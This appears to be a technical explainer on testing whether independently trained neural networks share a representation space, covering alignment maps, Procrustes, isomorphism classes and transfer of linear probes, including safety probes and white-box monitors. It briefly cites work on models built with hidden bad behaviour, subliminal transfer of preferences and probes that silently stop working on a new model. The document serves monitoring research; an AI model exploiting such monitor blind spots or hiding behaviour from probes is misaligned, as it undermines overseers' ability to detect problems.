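# Testing whether independently trained models share a representation space

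## What it means for separately trained models to share a representation space

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives. The numbers a layer computes for one input are the layer's activations for that input. Because the list has a fixed length, it can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. A model's representation space at a given layer is the vector space that contains these points, one for each input.

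In language models the space is large, with 4,096 dimensions in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Researchers usually take the vectors from the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) passes from one layer to the next. A transformer computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers must choose one vector per input, such as the one at the last token of the prompt.

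Training arranges the points so that their positions carry information. A network trained to recognise objects, for example, places pictures of cats near one another and pictures of cars elsewhere. A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading this information. It is a classifier that computes a score w·x + b from an activation vector x, where w is a list of weights and b is an offset. The weights define a direction, and the score depends only on how far x lies along it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" A few hundred labelled examples are enough to fit such a probe, and running it takes one dot product per input.

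### Why the raw coordinates do not match

Suppose models A and B each have a two-dimensional representation space, and B's points are A's points rotated 90 degrees about the origin. Four requests, two harmful and two harmless, might have these vectors. The probe, trained on model A, has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so it flags any request whose first coordinate is above zero.

| Request | Vector in A | Probe's score in A | Vector in B | Same probe's score in B |
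|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| Harmful 2 | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Harmless 1 | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 |
| Harmless 2 | (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 |

The probe makes no mistakes in A. In B, it flags one harmful request and one harmless one, which is no better than chance. But every distance between two requests is the same in B as in A, so harmful and harmless requests are just as far apart. We can correct the errors by rotating B's points back, sending each (u, v) to (v, −u), or equivalently by rotating the probe so that it reads B's second coordinate.

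Ordinary training doesn't push two models to represent harmfulness with the same direction, because the training objective scores only a model's outputs, not the coordinates of its internal representations. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that shuffling the units within a layer, and the outgoing weights to match, produces a network that computes exactly the same function. Where the operations on both sides of a space are linear, one can also multiply every vector by any invertible matrix M and the weights that read the vectors by M⁻¹, and the two changes cancel. Which of these equivalent arrangements a model ends up with depends on accidents such as the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

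Real networks can come close to the toy example. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) several times on images of handwritten digits, compressing each image to two numbers. The resulting clouds of points differed in orientation, but the distances between points were nearly the same. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, demonstrates this in higher dimensions with five autoencoders. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, produces almost identical pictures when fitted to each space separately, but badly misaligned ones when fitted to one space and applied to the other four.

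The toy example simplifies real networks in two ways. First, real networks can differ in which features they learn. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and paired each unit in one network with its most correlated unit in another. The best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, so some features had no single-unit counterpart. Second, any simple relation between two real spaces holds only where the data lie. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, warns against expecting it to extend to the whole of both spaces, for example to inputs unlike those in training. A map that works on news articles may not work on computer code.

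### Transfer between frozen models

In transfer without joint training, the tester applies a component trained on one model to another, keeping both models' weights frozen. To do this, the tester fits an alignment map, a function that carries vectors from one model's space into the other's, after both models have finished training. Suppose the component is a probe trained on model A, with weights w and bias b, and the map from B to A is a matrix M. The probe's score for a vector x from B is then w·(Mx) + b. This equals (Mᵀw)·x + b, so moving the vectors into A's space is equivalent to moving the probe into B's.

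Claims of transfer come in three grades, according to how much the tester has to know about which points correspond.

The most demanding test is transfer with no map, which generally fails between independently trained models. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, fed the output of one image classifier's early layers directly into the later layers of another. The combined network's first guess was wrong for more than 99% of images, against 43% for the intact network. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The probes performed at chance level, even though the two models have the same number of layers and residual streams of the same width.

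Most studies fit a map between the two spaces on paired inputs, also called anchors, which are shown to both models so that each input yields one vector in each space. For example, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits its maps on 12,800 neutral texts made from Wikipedia sentences and uses 3,200 more to set the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. It then runs a concept probe from model A on model B and compares it with B's own probe. Neutral texts are important because a map fitted on labelled examples of the concept could learn the classification task itself, and the transferred probe would get credit for what the map had learned.

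*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fits linear maps between every ordered pair of five models, one of which, Mamba, is not a transformer. For inputs left out of the fitting, the correct counterpart was the closest of 32 candidates to the mapped vector in 70% to 97% of cases, compared with about 3% by chance. This is promising, but such results can easily overstate how well the maps work. Each map had up to 2,048 × 2,048 free coefficients, about four million, estimated from 128 inputs. Picking one candidate out of 32 is also a lenient test, because the mapped vector can be far from the right answer and still be closer to it than to the 31 wrong ones.

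Bakker and Louizos describe each input by its angles to a few hundred anchors, which avoids fitting a map. Their method still needs paired inputs because both models have to process the same anchors.

The remaining grade is a map found without pairs. The tester has a cloud of points from each model but no list of which points match, and must infer the correspondence from the shapes of the clouds. Success is therefore stronger evidence than success with pairs. Bakker and Louizos tried a version of this by hiding the identities of their anchors. From pairwise distances alone, they recovered 20.7% of the matches, against 0.16% by chance, though most matches were still wrong.

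### What counts as independent training

A transfer result is only interesting if there was no direct reason for the two models to agree. Here, independently trained models are ones that share no weights, initialisation (the random values from which training starts) or loss (the quantity that training minimises), and are not linked by distillation.

Common initialisation is the easiest of these to overlook, since most released models descend from some other model. Tsatsos took probes trained on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each: the developer's chat version and a reasoning version. Although the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, the probes' AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores above a randomly chosen safe one) changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. The probes therefore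 transferred without a map, which fails between Llama and Mistral. The obvious explanation is that the successors started from the base model's weights and stayed close to them. This is consistent with an earlier result that Tsatsos cites. MacDiarmid and colleagues built models with hidden bad behaviour and found that directions for detecting it transferred between models with the same base, but not between models with different bases.

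Sharing only the start of training may be enough for two networks to reach related solutions. Maiorca describes an experiment by Frankle and colleagues in which a small image classifier was copied after 3% of training and the copies were then trained on data in different orders. Error still stayed low along the straight line between their final weights.

Distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher, can make the student resemble the teacher even if the two began from different weights. The best-known evidence is subliminal learning, in which a teacher that prefers some animal passes the preference to a student through data with every explicit mention of the animal filtered out. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that the preference can pass between models that differ in initialisation, training corpus, size or architecture, although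 the first account of the effect suggested that teacher and student might need the same initialisation. A difference in architecture therefore doesn't prove that two models are independent, and a tester who cannot see what a model trained on cannot fully rule out distillation.

Joint objectives are a clearer case. Image–text contrastive training trains an image encoder and a text encoder to place a picture and its caption close together. If the two spaces then match, they do so because the loss directly trained them to match.

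It is harder to decide whether models trained on overlapping data count as independent. Two language models trained by different companies have probably read much of the same web, but the usual definition counts them as independent because excluding such pairs would leave almost nothing to study. The overlap still limits what a positive result can mean. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity it finds among language models to the shared statistics of natural language and the shared biases of the transformer architecture. Neither explanation requires the models to have discovered anything about the world beyond their text. A pair with different corpora and different architectures therefore provides better evidence than two runs of the same training recipe, and a report of transfer should state which kind of pair it used.

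### How the idea developed

The method began with word vectors, which give each word a fixed position learned from the words around it. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) trained separate models on English and Spanish. They then fitted a matrix W on the 5,000 most frequent words by minimising Σ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖², where xᵢ is the vector of an English word and zᵢ that of its Spanish translation, and tested it on the next 1,000. With corpora of several billion words, the Spanish vector nearest to Wxᵢ was that of the exact dictionary translation for 53% of the test words, and the translation was among the nearest five for 75%. The abstract's figure of almost 90% applies to roughly the half of the words for which the method's confidence scores were highest.

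Lenc and Vedaldi later joined two image classifiers through a fitted linear layer, a technique now called stitching, and reduced the error from above 99% to between 43% and 50%, depending on the depth of the join. In 2015, Li and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn common subspaces (sets of directions) without learning the same individual axes. Relative representations, introduced in 2022, replace coordinates with similarities to anchors. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) returns to this thesis. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares models in spaces built from their derivatives. In 49 of its 56 late-layer pairings of language models, a pure rotation, which is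 a simpler kind of map, picked out the intended word at least as well as a general linear map.

### What is at stake, and the order of a test

The practical interest comes mainly from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. A safety team that replaces its model has to collect labelled examples again, extract activations, choose a layer, and fit and validate a new probe. Feature dictionaries, large sets of directions that researchers have extracted from a model's activations and tried to interpret one by one, also have to be rebuilt. Reusing probes and dictionaries would avoid much of that work, and reuse already succeeds in some cases between related models. Tsatsos reports an earlier finding that a dictionary made for the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary made for the chat version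 itself. The same approach worked poorly for one of Google's Gemma models.

Results between independently trained models are also mixed. When Bakker and Louizos used other models to choose which probe to transfer, the transferred probes kept 85% to 99% of the same-model score above chance, depending on the task. But their probes for predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct fell to near chance on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, even though a probe trained on that model predicted this well enough. This kind of failure is dangerous in a monitor because, when a probe raises no alarms on a new model, there may be nothing wrong or the probe may have stopped working.

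Testing a claimed shared space therefore requires several steps before anyone tries the probe. The tester first decides which kind of isomorphism is at issue, meaning which invertible maps are allowed and what structure they must preserve. The tester then fits the map, scores it on unseen inputs, and runs negative controls, which repeat the analysis where no real correspondence exists. Varying the number of paired inputs shows whether the score has levelled off or is still an artefact of a small sample, and counting the shared dimensions shows how much of each space the map covers. If the claim is that geometry alone suffices, the tester withholds the pairs and tries to recover them. The tester then tries the map in use, first with classifiers and output layers, and then with features, steering directions (vectors added to activations to change a model's behaviour) and whole internal states.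 It is worth asking whether the shared directions have the same meaning in both models only after these results are available.

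## Choosing which kind of isomorphism to test

Anyone who claims that two representation spaces are isomorphic has to say which structure the map preserves, because the same two models can pass a test for one kind of structure and fail a test for another. The table lists the main kinds of isomorphism, from strictest to loosest.

| Allowed map | What it preserves | What may differ | What would refute the claim |
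|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation of units | The role of each unit | The order of the units | Units in one model with no close counterpart in the other |
| Rotation or reflection, after subtracting the means | All distances and angles | The directions of the axes | Inputs that are close together in one model and far apart in the other |
| Invertible linear or affine map | Straight lines, and which classes a linear probe can separate | Distances and angles | A concept that a linear probe can read in only one of the models |
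| Smooth invertible nonlinear map | Which inputs have distinct vectors, and how many dimensions they vary along | Distances, angles and linear readability | Almost nothing, unless the tester limits the map's complexity |
| No map, only shared neighbourhoods | Which inputs lie closest to a given input | All longer-range arrangement | Neighbour lists that overlap no more than chance |

Each of the first four classes in the table contains the one above it, so the error on the fitting data cannot rise from one class to the next. A better fit therefore doesn't justify the looser claim by itself, and the tester has to consider how much the error falls. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, compared three classes on the same pairs of models. For two separately trained copies of the small language model Pythia-160M, the average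 error, as a fraction of the width of the point cloud, was 0.219 with a permutation, 0.150 with a rotation and rescaling, and 0.131 with a general linear map. Most of the improvement came from allowing rotation. For a pair of masked autoencoders (networks trained to fill in hidden parts of an image), the general linear map reduced the error much more, from 0.109 to 0.036.

The operations around a layer can suggest which kind of isomorphism to test first. If the next operation acts on each unit separately, as many nonlinearities do, permuting the units only reorders the output, but rotating the space changes the result. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) builds on this by proving that when the task is hard enough and the networks really use their nonlinearities, an affine match across adjacent layers forces the individual axes to match too, up to order and scale. The image classifiers of Li and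 colleagues did not fully match in this way, since some units had no good counterpart.

The evidence for rotation is strongest in models like CLIP, which place images and captions in one space. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, fitted an orthogonal map between two such models using only their image vectors, and found that the same map also aligned their text vectors. This is a demanding test because images and texts occupy separate regions of each space, so a map could fit one region and fail to fit the other. The training loss also gives a reason to expect rotation, since it depends only on dot products between image and text vectors of length one. Gupta and colleagues prove that if two models agree on these dot products for a small set of anchors, a single orthogonal map must relate them. This result doesn't extend to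 the hidden layers of a language model, where the vectors don't have length one and the loss doesn't depend only on their dot products.

A tester might allow nonlinear maps because some features may not be encoded linearly, but these maps can fit too much. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) studies maps between a network and a hand-written algorithm that is supposed to describe it. Under mild conditions, an unrestricted nonlinear map can align any algorithm with any network. In experiments, the alignment was nearly perfect even for networks with random, untrained weights, and it held on unseen test data. Testing on held-out inputs is therefore not enough, and a tester who allows nonlinear maps should limit their complexity in advance. Stricter classes of map can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a network with an extra neuron that has no effect on the output.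 A rotation can still mix that neuron with a direction the network does use, so that the mixture looks like one feature.

Showing that two models have similar neighbourhoods doesn't give a map between their representation spaces, so it doesn't let you transfer a probe from one model to the other. Neighbourhood similarity is still worth testing separately, because *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that models can have similar neighbourhoods even when the longer distances between their representations differ.

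### Stating the claim with an error and a rank

No two real models match exactly, so the claim needs a tolerance. Let f_A(x) and f_B(x) be the vectors that models A and B compute for input x, with means μ_A and μ_B. Let D be a distribution of inputs, H a class of invertible maps, and ε an error between 0 and 1. The two spaces are approximately isomorphic if some h in H satisfies both of these conditions, with averages taken over D:

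- E‖f_B(x) − h(f_A(x))‖² ≤ ε · E‖f_B(x) − μ_B‖²
- E‖f_A(x) − h⁻¹(f_B(x))‖² ≤ ε · E‖f_A(x) − μ_A‖²

An error of ε = 0.1 means the map accounts for at least 90% of the variance in each direction. The tester has to estimate this error on inputs not used to fit h.

The choice of D matters because an average can hide a failure on rare inputs. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a map could misplace every harmful prompt and barely change ε. Nelson and colleagues use a stricter definition, which bounds the error on essentially every input and requires this for every pair of models that minimise the training loss. This definition suits a theorem, but no finite sample can confirm that it holds.

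Often it is realistic to claim only that the models share some directions. To test this claim, the tester chooses matrices P_A and P_B, each with k orthonormal rows, and replaces f_A(x) with P_A f_A(x) and f_B(x) with P_B f_B(x) in both conditions. The map h now acts on k-dimensional vectors, so the models can have different widths. The tester should report k and the share of each model's variance that the chosen directions contain, because the claim can be true but trivial, for instance if both models have one direction that tracks the length of the text.

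### Why one good map is not enough

A map can work well in one direction just because one model's representation contains the other's. Suppose A represents each input as (u, v) and B represents it as (u, v, w), where the three quantities are independent and have equal variance. Dropping w maps B to A with an R² of 1. The best map from A to B has an R² of only 2/3, because nothing in A predicts w. This can happen even when the models have equal widths, since A could store (u, v, u + v), which has three coordinates but only two dimensions of information.

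Fitting a separate map in each direction and getting good scores for both is better evidence than a good score in one direction, but the two maps might not undo each other. The tester should also map vectors from A to B and back, and measure how far they land from where they started. For a linear map, reporting the condition number also helps. This is the ratio between the most and the least that the map stretches any direction. When it is large, the map is mathematically invertible, but inverting it magnifies small errors.

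Round trips between two models' spaces can't replace paired inputs. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that requiring vectors to return to their starting point determines the map between the spaces only up to an arbitrary invertible transformation. Any invertible matrix R followed by R⁻¹ gives a perfect round trip, even if R maps every cat vector to a car vector.

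Three or more models can overlap in pairs without all sharing the same thing. Suppose A holds dimensions (u, v), B holds (v, w) and C holds (w, u). Every pair has one dimension in common, but mapping from A to B to C loses everything, because A passes only v to B and C has no v. Testers can detect this by fitting the maps from A to B, B to C and A to C separately, then comparing the composed map with the direct one. Gupta and colleagues ran this check on triples of their models, and the composed map did almost as well as the direct one. In *Multi-Way Representation Alignment*, Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) warn that separately fitted maps often disagree when composed. They instead fit one rotation from each model into a common reference space and route every translation through it. This makes all routes agree by construction, so their agreement is not evidence that the models all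 share the same thing.

### When theory predicts a linear relation

The best-known theoretical reason to expect a linear match comes from Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Their theorem covers models that turn a final vector into probabilities with a softmax, as most language models do. Let f(x) be the vector that the last layer computes for a text x, and g(y) the output vector that the model has learned for token y. The probability that y comes next is

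p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose two models have the same vocabulary and the same width M, and give identical probabilities to every next token after every text. Suppose also that the output vectors are diverse enough, meaning that there are M pairs of tokens for which the differences g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent in both models. Then one invertible matrix carries the first model's final vectors into the second's. Writing the second model's functions with a prime, the proof takes four steps:

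1. For any tokens a and b, the ratio p(a | x)/p(b | x) is the same in both models. The sum in the denominator cancels.
2. Taking logarithms gives (g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).
3. Put the M differences into the columns of matrices L and L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. Diversity makes both matrices invertible, so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). The matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every text.

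The diversity condition is easy to satisfy because vocabularies are much larger than model widths. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most a few thousand. The other conditions are harder to satisfy because models from different developers often have different vocabularies, and no two independently trained models give exactly the same probabilities. The theorem also covers only the last layer, while most probes use earlier ones.

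Roeder and colleagues compared the four public sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were more linearly related to each other than three earlier layers were, as the theorem would suggest. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers. If the rest of the network changes local distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the earlier representations match up to a rotation, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). L is hard to measure in a real network and could be large.

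### Similar outputs with different representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models' output distributions does not guarantee that their representations are nearly linearly related. KL divergence is the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is the quantity that ordinary training reduces.

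Their construction starts with a classifier whose output vectors all have length ρ, and each input's vector is closest in direction to the output vector of its predicted label. A second classifier reassigns the output vectors among the labels and moves each cluster of inputs along with its label. Both classifiers predict the same labels, but different clusters are now neighbours, and no linear map relates the two arrangements. The classifiers disagree only about the probabilities of the unlikely labels. As ρ grows, those probabilities shrink towards zero, and so does the KL divergence between the classifiers. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none, never exceeded 0.001.

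Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one run the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", while in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The two models had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This example is weaker than the theorem because the models' outputs were not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. It shows only that models with equal performance can have dissimilar representations.

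Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that a small average difference between two models' logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) before the softmax, forces a high canonical correlation between their representations. A small KL divergence implies a small logit difference only if no label's probability is too close to zero, and even then the bound is very loose. With 50,000 tokens, their formula multiplies the divergence by at least 23 million. They also distilled students from a teacher on a simple synthetic task. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities had a mean canonical correlation with the teacher of 0.58, compared with 0.999 for students that matched its logits, although both groups were 99.9% accurate. A tester therefore can't infer a shared space from matching benchmark scores and has to measure the representations directly.

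### The symmetry argument in Social-JEPA

In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim about models trained to predict their own representations. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder f turns a visible part of a scene, x_c, and a hidden part, x_t, into vectors. A predictor p then estimates the hidden part's vector from the visible part's, and the loss is the average of ‖p(f(x_c)) − f(x_t)‖².

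If an encoder f and predictor p have zero loss, then so do the encoder Af and the predictor z ↦ Ap(A⁻¹z), for any invertible matrix A. From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the objective pushes independently trained models into the same linear equivalence class.

The conclusion does not follow, because the algebra shows only that every invertible linear transformation of an optimal solution is optimal. The claim requires the converse, that every optimal solution is such a transformation of every other. A constant encoder is a counterexample. If f gives every input the same vector, the predictor only has to repeat it and the loss is zero, yet no invertible map connects this encoder to a useful one. The argument also works for nonlinear maps. If we replace A with any invertible function φ, the encoder φ(f(x)) with the predictor φ(p(φ⁻¹(z))) again has zero loss, so the same reasoning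 would imply only that the models are related by some arbitrary nonlinear map.

Real training doesn't reach zero loss, and the symmetry is even weaker when the loss is above zero. Rotations leave the loss unchanged, but shrinking all the vectors tenfold cuts it a hundredfold, which pushes training towards the constant solution. In practice, JEPA training includes methods that prevent this collapse, but the symmetry argument doesn't use them. According to an appendix to the paper, the theory doesn't guarantee a linear relation between all optimal solutions.

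A valid proof needs further assumptions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a variant that forces the vectors to follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, which excludes constant encoders. It assumes that the world consists of independent Gaussian variables and that two views of a scene have correlation ρ in each variable, with ρ between 0 and 1. The linear part of a learned coordinate then has correlation ρ between views, the quadratic part ρ², the cubic part ρ³, and so on. Any nonlinear part therefore raises the loss, so every optimal encoder recovers the true variables up to a rotation, and any two optimal encoders are rotations of each other. The guarantee weakens gradually as the loss rises above its minimum, but it depends on the Gaussian assumption. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to quantities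 such as directions and rotations, and finds that the distribution imposed on the vectors should reflect the geometry of those quantities.

Social-JEPA supports its claim with experiments rather than a proof. Zhang and colleagues trained separate image encoders on different views of the same scenes, fitted a 384 × 384 linear map on paired views, and tested it on held-out scenes. The held-out R² was 0.891 for photographs of toys taken from angles 160 degrees apart and 0.852 for front and rear cameras on a car. The map for the toys had a condition number of 1.68, so it was fairly close to a rotation, although the paper's definition allows any invertible linear map.

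These scores are high, but they don't show that JEPA training produces the match. On the toys, a masked autoencoder reached 0.882 and MoCo v3, a contrastive method, reached 0.987. Scrambling the pixels, which destroys the objects, still left an R² of 0.616, although agreement about distances fell from 0.872 to 0.280. The ImageNet evidence is also hard to interpret, because the paper gives an R² of 0.873 for JEPA in one comparison and 0.489 in another.

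The map also did little to help a linear probe transfer between models. A probe from one model scored 49.59% on the other without the map and 51.70% with it. If chance was near 50%, the probe failed in both cases. If chance was much lower, the two models already shared much of their coordinate system without the map, which separately trained models should not do.

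## Fitting a map between two spaces and scoring it

Zhang and colleagues reported high R² values alongside a map that barely helped a probe, so a single score can be a poor predictor of transfer. Any score also depends on choices such as which texts to use, which tokens to compare and how to fit the map. Poor choices can make unrelated spaces look alike or hide a real match.

### Preparing the paired vectors

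A map usually works best on inputs like those used to fit it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fitted maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on neutral text. The maps predicted 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the question answers and Yelp reviews that the probes had to classify. It therefore makes sense to add unlabelled text of the kind the transferred component will process to the fitting data, as long as none of it appears in the final test.

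Different models often split the same text into different tokens, so we can't always pair tokens by their order. In an example from *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025), one tokenizer splits "formula" into "for", "m" and "ula", while another splits it into "form" and "ula". Pairing by order would match "m" with "ula". Instead, we can pair tokens that end at the same character position. The tokens end at positions 3, 4 and 7 in one model and at 4 and 7 in the other, so we compare "m" with "form" and "ula" with "ula". The first comparison is fair because most language models process text from left to right, and by position 4 both models have processed the same text.

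*CSD* (2026) finds the positions where a token ends in both sequences by stepping through them together, always adding a token to the one that is behind until the ends match. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a looser rule, pairing each token with the other model's first token that ends at the same position or later. This keeps every token, but it pairs "for" with "form", so one model has seen a letter that the other hasn't.

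Matching by text rarely fails. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) aligned 992 of 1,000 texts between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and *SharedSAE* (2026) fully aligned 11,496 of 11,505 chunks across four tokenizers. Seven of the nine failures in *SharedSAE* came from Khmer, Hebrew and Lao text, where a token can end partway through a character. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) instead matches byte positions, which exist even inside a character, and pools the vectors within each shared span.

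To compare sentences, the tester also has to pool each sentence's token vectors into one. The choice of unit and pooling method can change the result a lot. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared small language models that had each learned a different language, using translated sentences as pairs. The average CKA (a similarity score between 0 and 1, defined below) was 0.70 when they averaged all the token vectors in a sentence, 0.76 when they gave later tokens more weight, and 0.36 when they compared individual words with their translations.

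The first token can badly distort an average of token vectors. In many transformers, a few coordinates of its vector are orders of magnitude larger than normal in the intermediate layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that over 98% of vocabulary items produce these large values when they come first, so the effect has almost nothing to do with meaning. Suppose a text has ten tokens, and the first vector has length 1,000 while the others have length 1. The first token contributes a component of about 100 to the average and the rest contribute at most 0.9 combined, so every text ends up with nearly the same vector. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) encountered this problem, finding cosine similarities close to 1.000 even for random pairs of words.

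Dropping the first token fixes most of this, but Sun and colleagues found the same spikes at some full stops and line breaks, so they can still affect tests that represent a sentence by its last token. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* also excludes any vector more than twice as long as the median. When a filter removes an input from one model, the tester has to remove it from the other too so that the rows still correspond.

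The next step is to subtract the mean vector from each model's data and, if necessary, rescale. The means and scales should come from the training inputs alone, or information about the test set leaks into the fit. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) computes its means on training words and applies them unchanged to test words. Dividing a whole cloud of points by one number preserves its shape, but dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation changes the relative distances. If a rotation fits well after per-coordinate scaling, the original spaces still may not have been rotations of each other.

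The tester should split the data by document or item. Tokens from one document share a topic and much of their context, so a random split of tokens puts near-copies of the training data in the test set. Duplicates cause the same problem. The safety data in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) have 76,000 rows but only about 21,000 unique texts. For a model with 5,120 dimensions, that is about 15 rows per dimension but only about 4 unique texts per dimension. For single words, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* uses a stricter split in which no test word shares a stem with a training word.

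Finally, the tester has to choose layers without looking at the test results. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 possible layer pairs, and the best of 576 noisy scores will tend to be too high. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fixed a layer about 44% of the way through each model in advance. In a later sweep, probes at that layer came within 0.004 AUC of the best one. If there is no good reason to fix a layer in advance, the tester can choose it on a separate validation set. The choice matters because studies have found alignment at different depths. Zhou and colleagues got their best matches in layers 6 to 8 of 12, whereas Gorbett and Jana found that linear alignment worked only in the last one or two layers of their models.

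### Orthogonal Procrustes

Let X be a matrix with one row for each input, holding model A's centred vector, and let Y hold model B's vectors in the same order. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the matrix R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖², the sum of the squared errors, subject to RᵀR = I. The constraint allows only rotations and reflections. For two spaces of equal width, the solution follows from a short calculation:

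1. Expanding the square gives ‖XR‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so ‖XR‖² = ‖X‖², and only the last term depends on R. We therefore want to maximise tr(RᵀXᵀY).
2. Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries σᵢ ≥ 0.
3. The trace then equals Σᵢ σᵢzᵢᵢ, where the zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀRᵀU. Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1.
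4. The maximum occurs when Z = I, which gives R = UVᵀ.

For example, suppose three inputs have the vectors (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in A, and (0, 2), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) in B. Both sets already have mean zero. Multiplying out gives XᵀY = [[0, 6], [−2, 0]], with singular values 6 and 2. We can take U = I and Vᵀ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], so

R = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]].

Multiplying each of A's vectors x by R gives B's vector y exactly. A probe on A with weights w = (1, 0) scores the three inputs 2, −1 and −1. Since y = xR, x = yRᵀ, and the probe's score x·w equals y·(Rᵀw). The transferred probe is therefore Rᵀw = (0, 1), which gives B's vectors the same scores.

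A rotation transforms probes and steering vectors in the same way, but a map that stretches the space does not. Suppose B represents A's vector (x₁, x₂) as (2x₁, x₂). A steering vector of (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 1) in B, but a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (½, 1) to give the same scores. In general, the map from A to B transforms steering vectors, and the transpose of the map from B to A transforms probes.

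Procrustes also works for spaces of different widths. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) pads the narrower vectors with zeros until the widths match. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* applies the same formula to the rectangular matrix XᵀY, and the resulting map projects onto a matched subspace and rotates within it. If one model's vectors have larger norms, the tester can multiply R by a single scale factor. The best value is the sum of the singular values divided by ‖X‖², which is 8/8 = 1 in the example.

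The main reason to use Procrustes is that a good fit on new inputs implies that the two spaces have similar distances and angles. It also has no penalty or other setting to choose. It should be fitted directly, rather than by fitting an unrestricted linear map and then replacing it with the nearest rotation. When Maiorca and colleagues used both methods to connect text encoders to classifiers of question types, the indirect method reached an accuracy of 0.57, compared with 0.79 for Procrustes.

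### Ridge and reduced-rank regression

A ridge map can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it. It minimises ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖², and the solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

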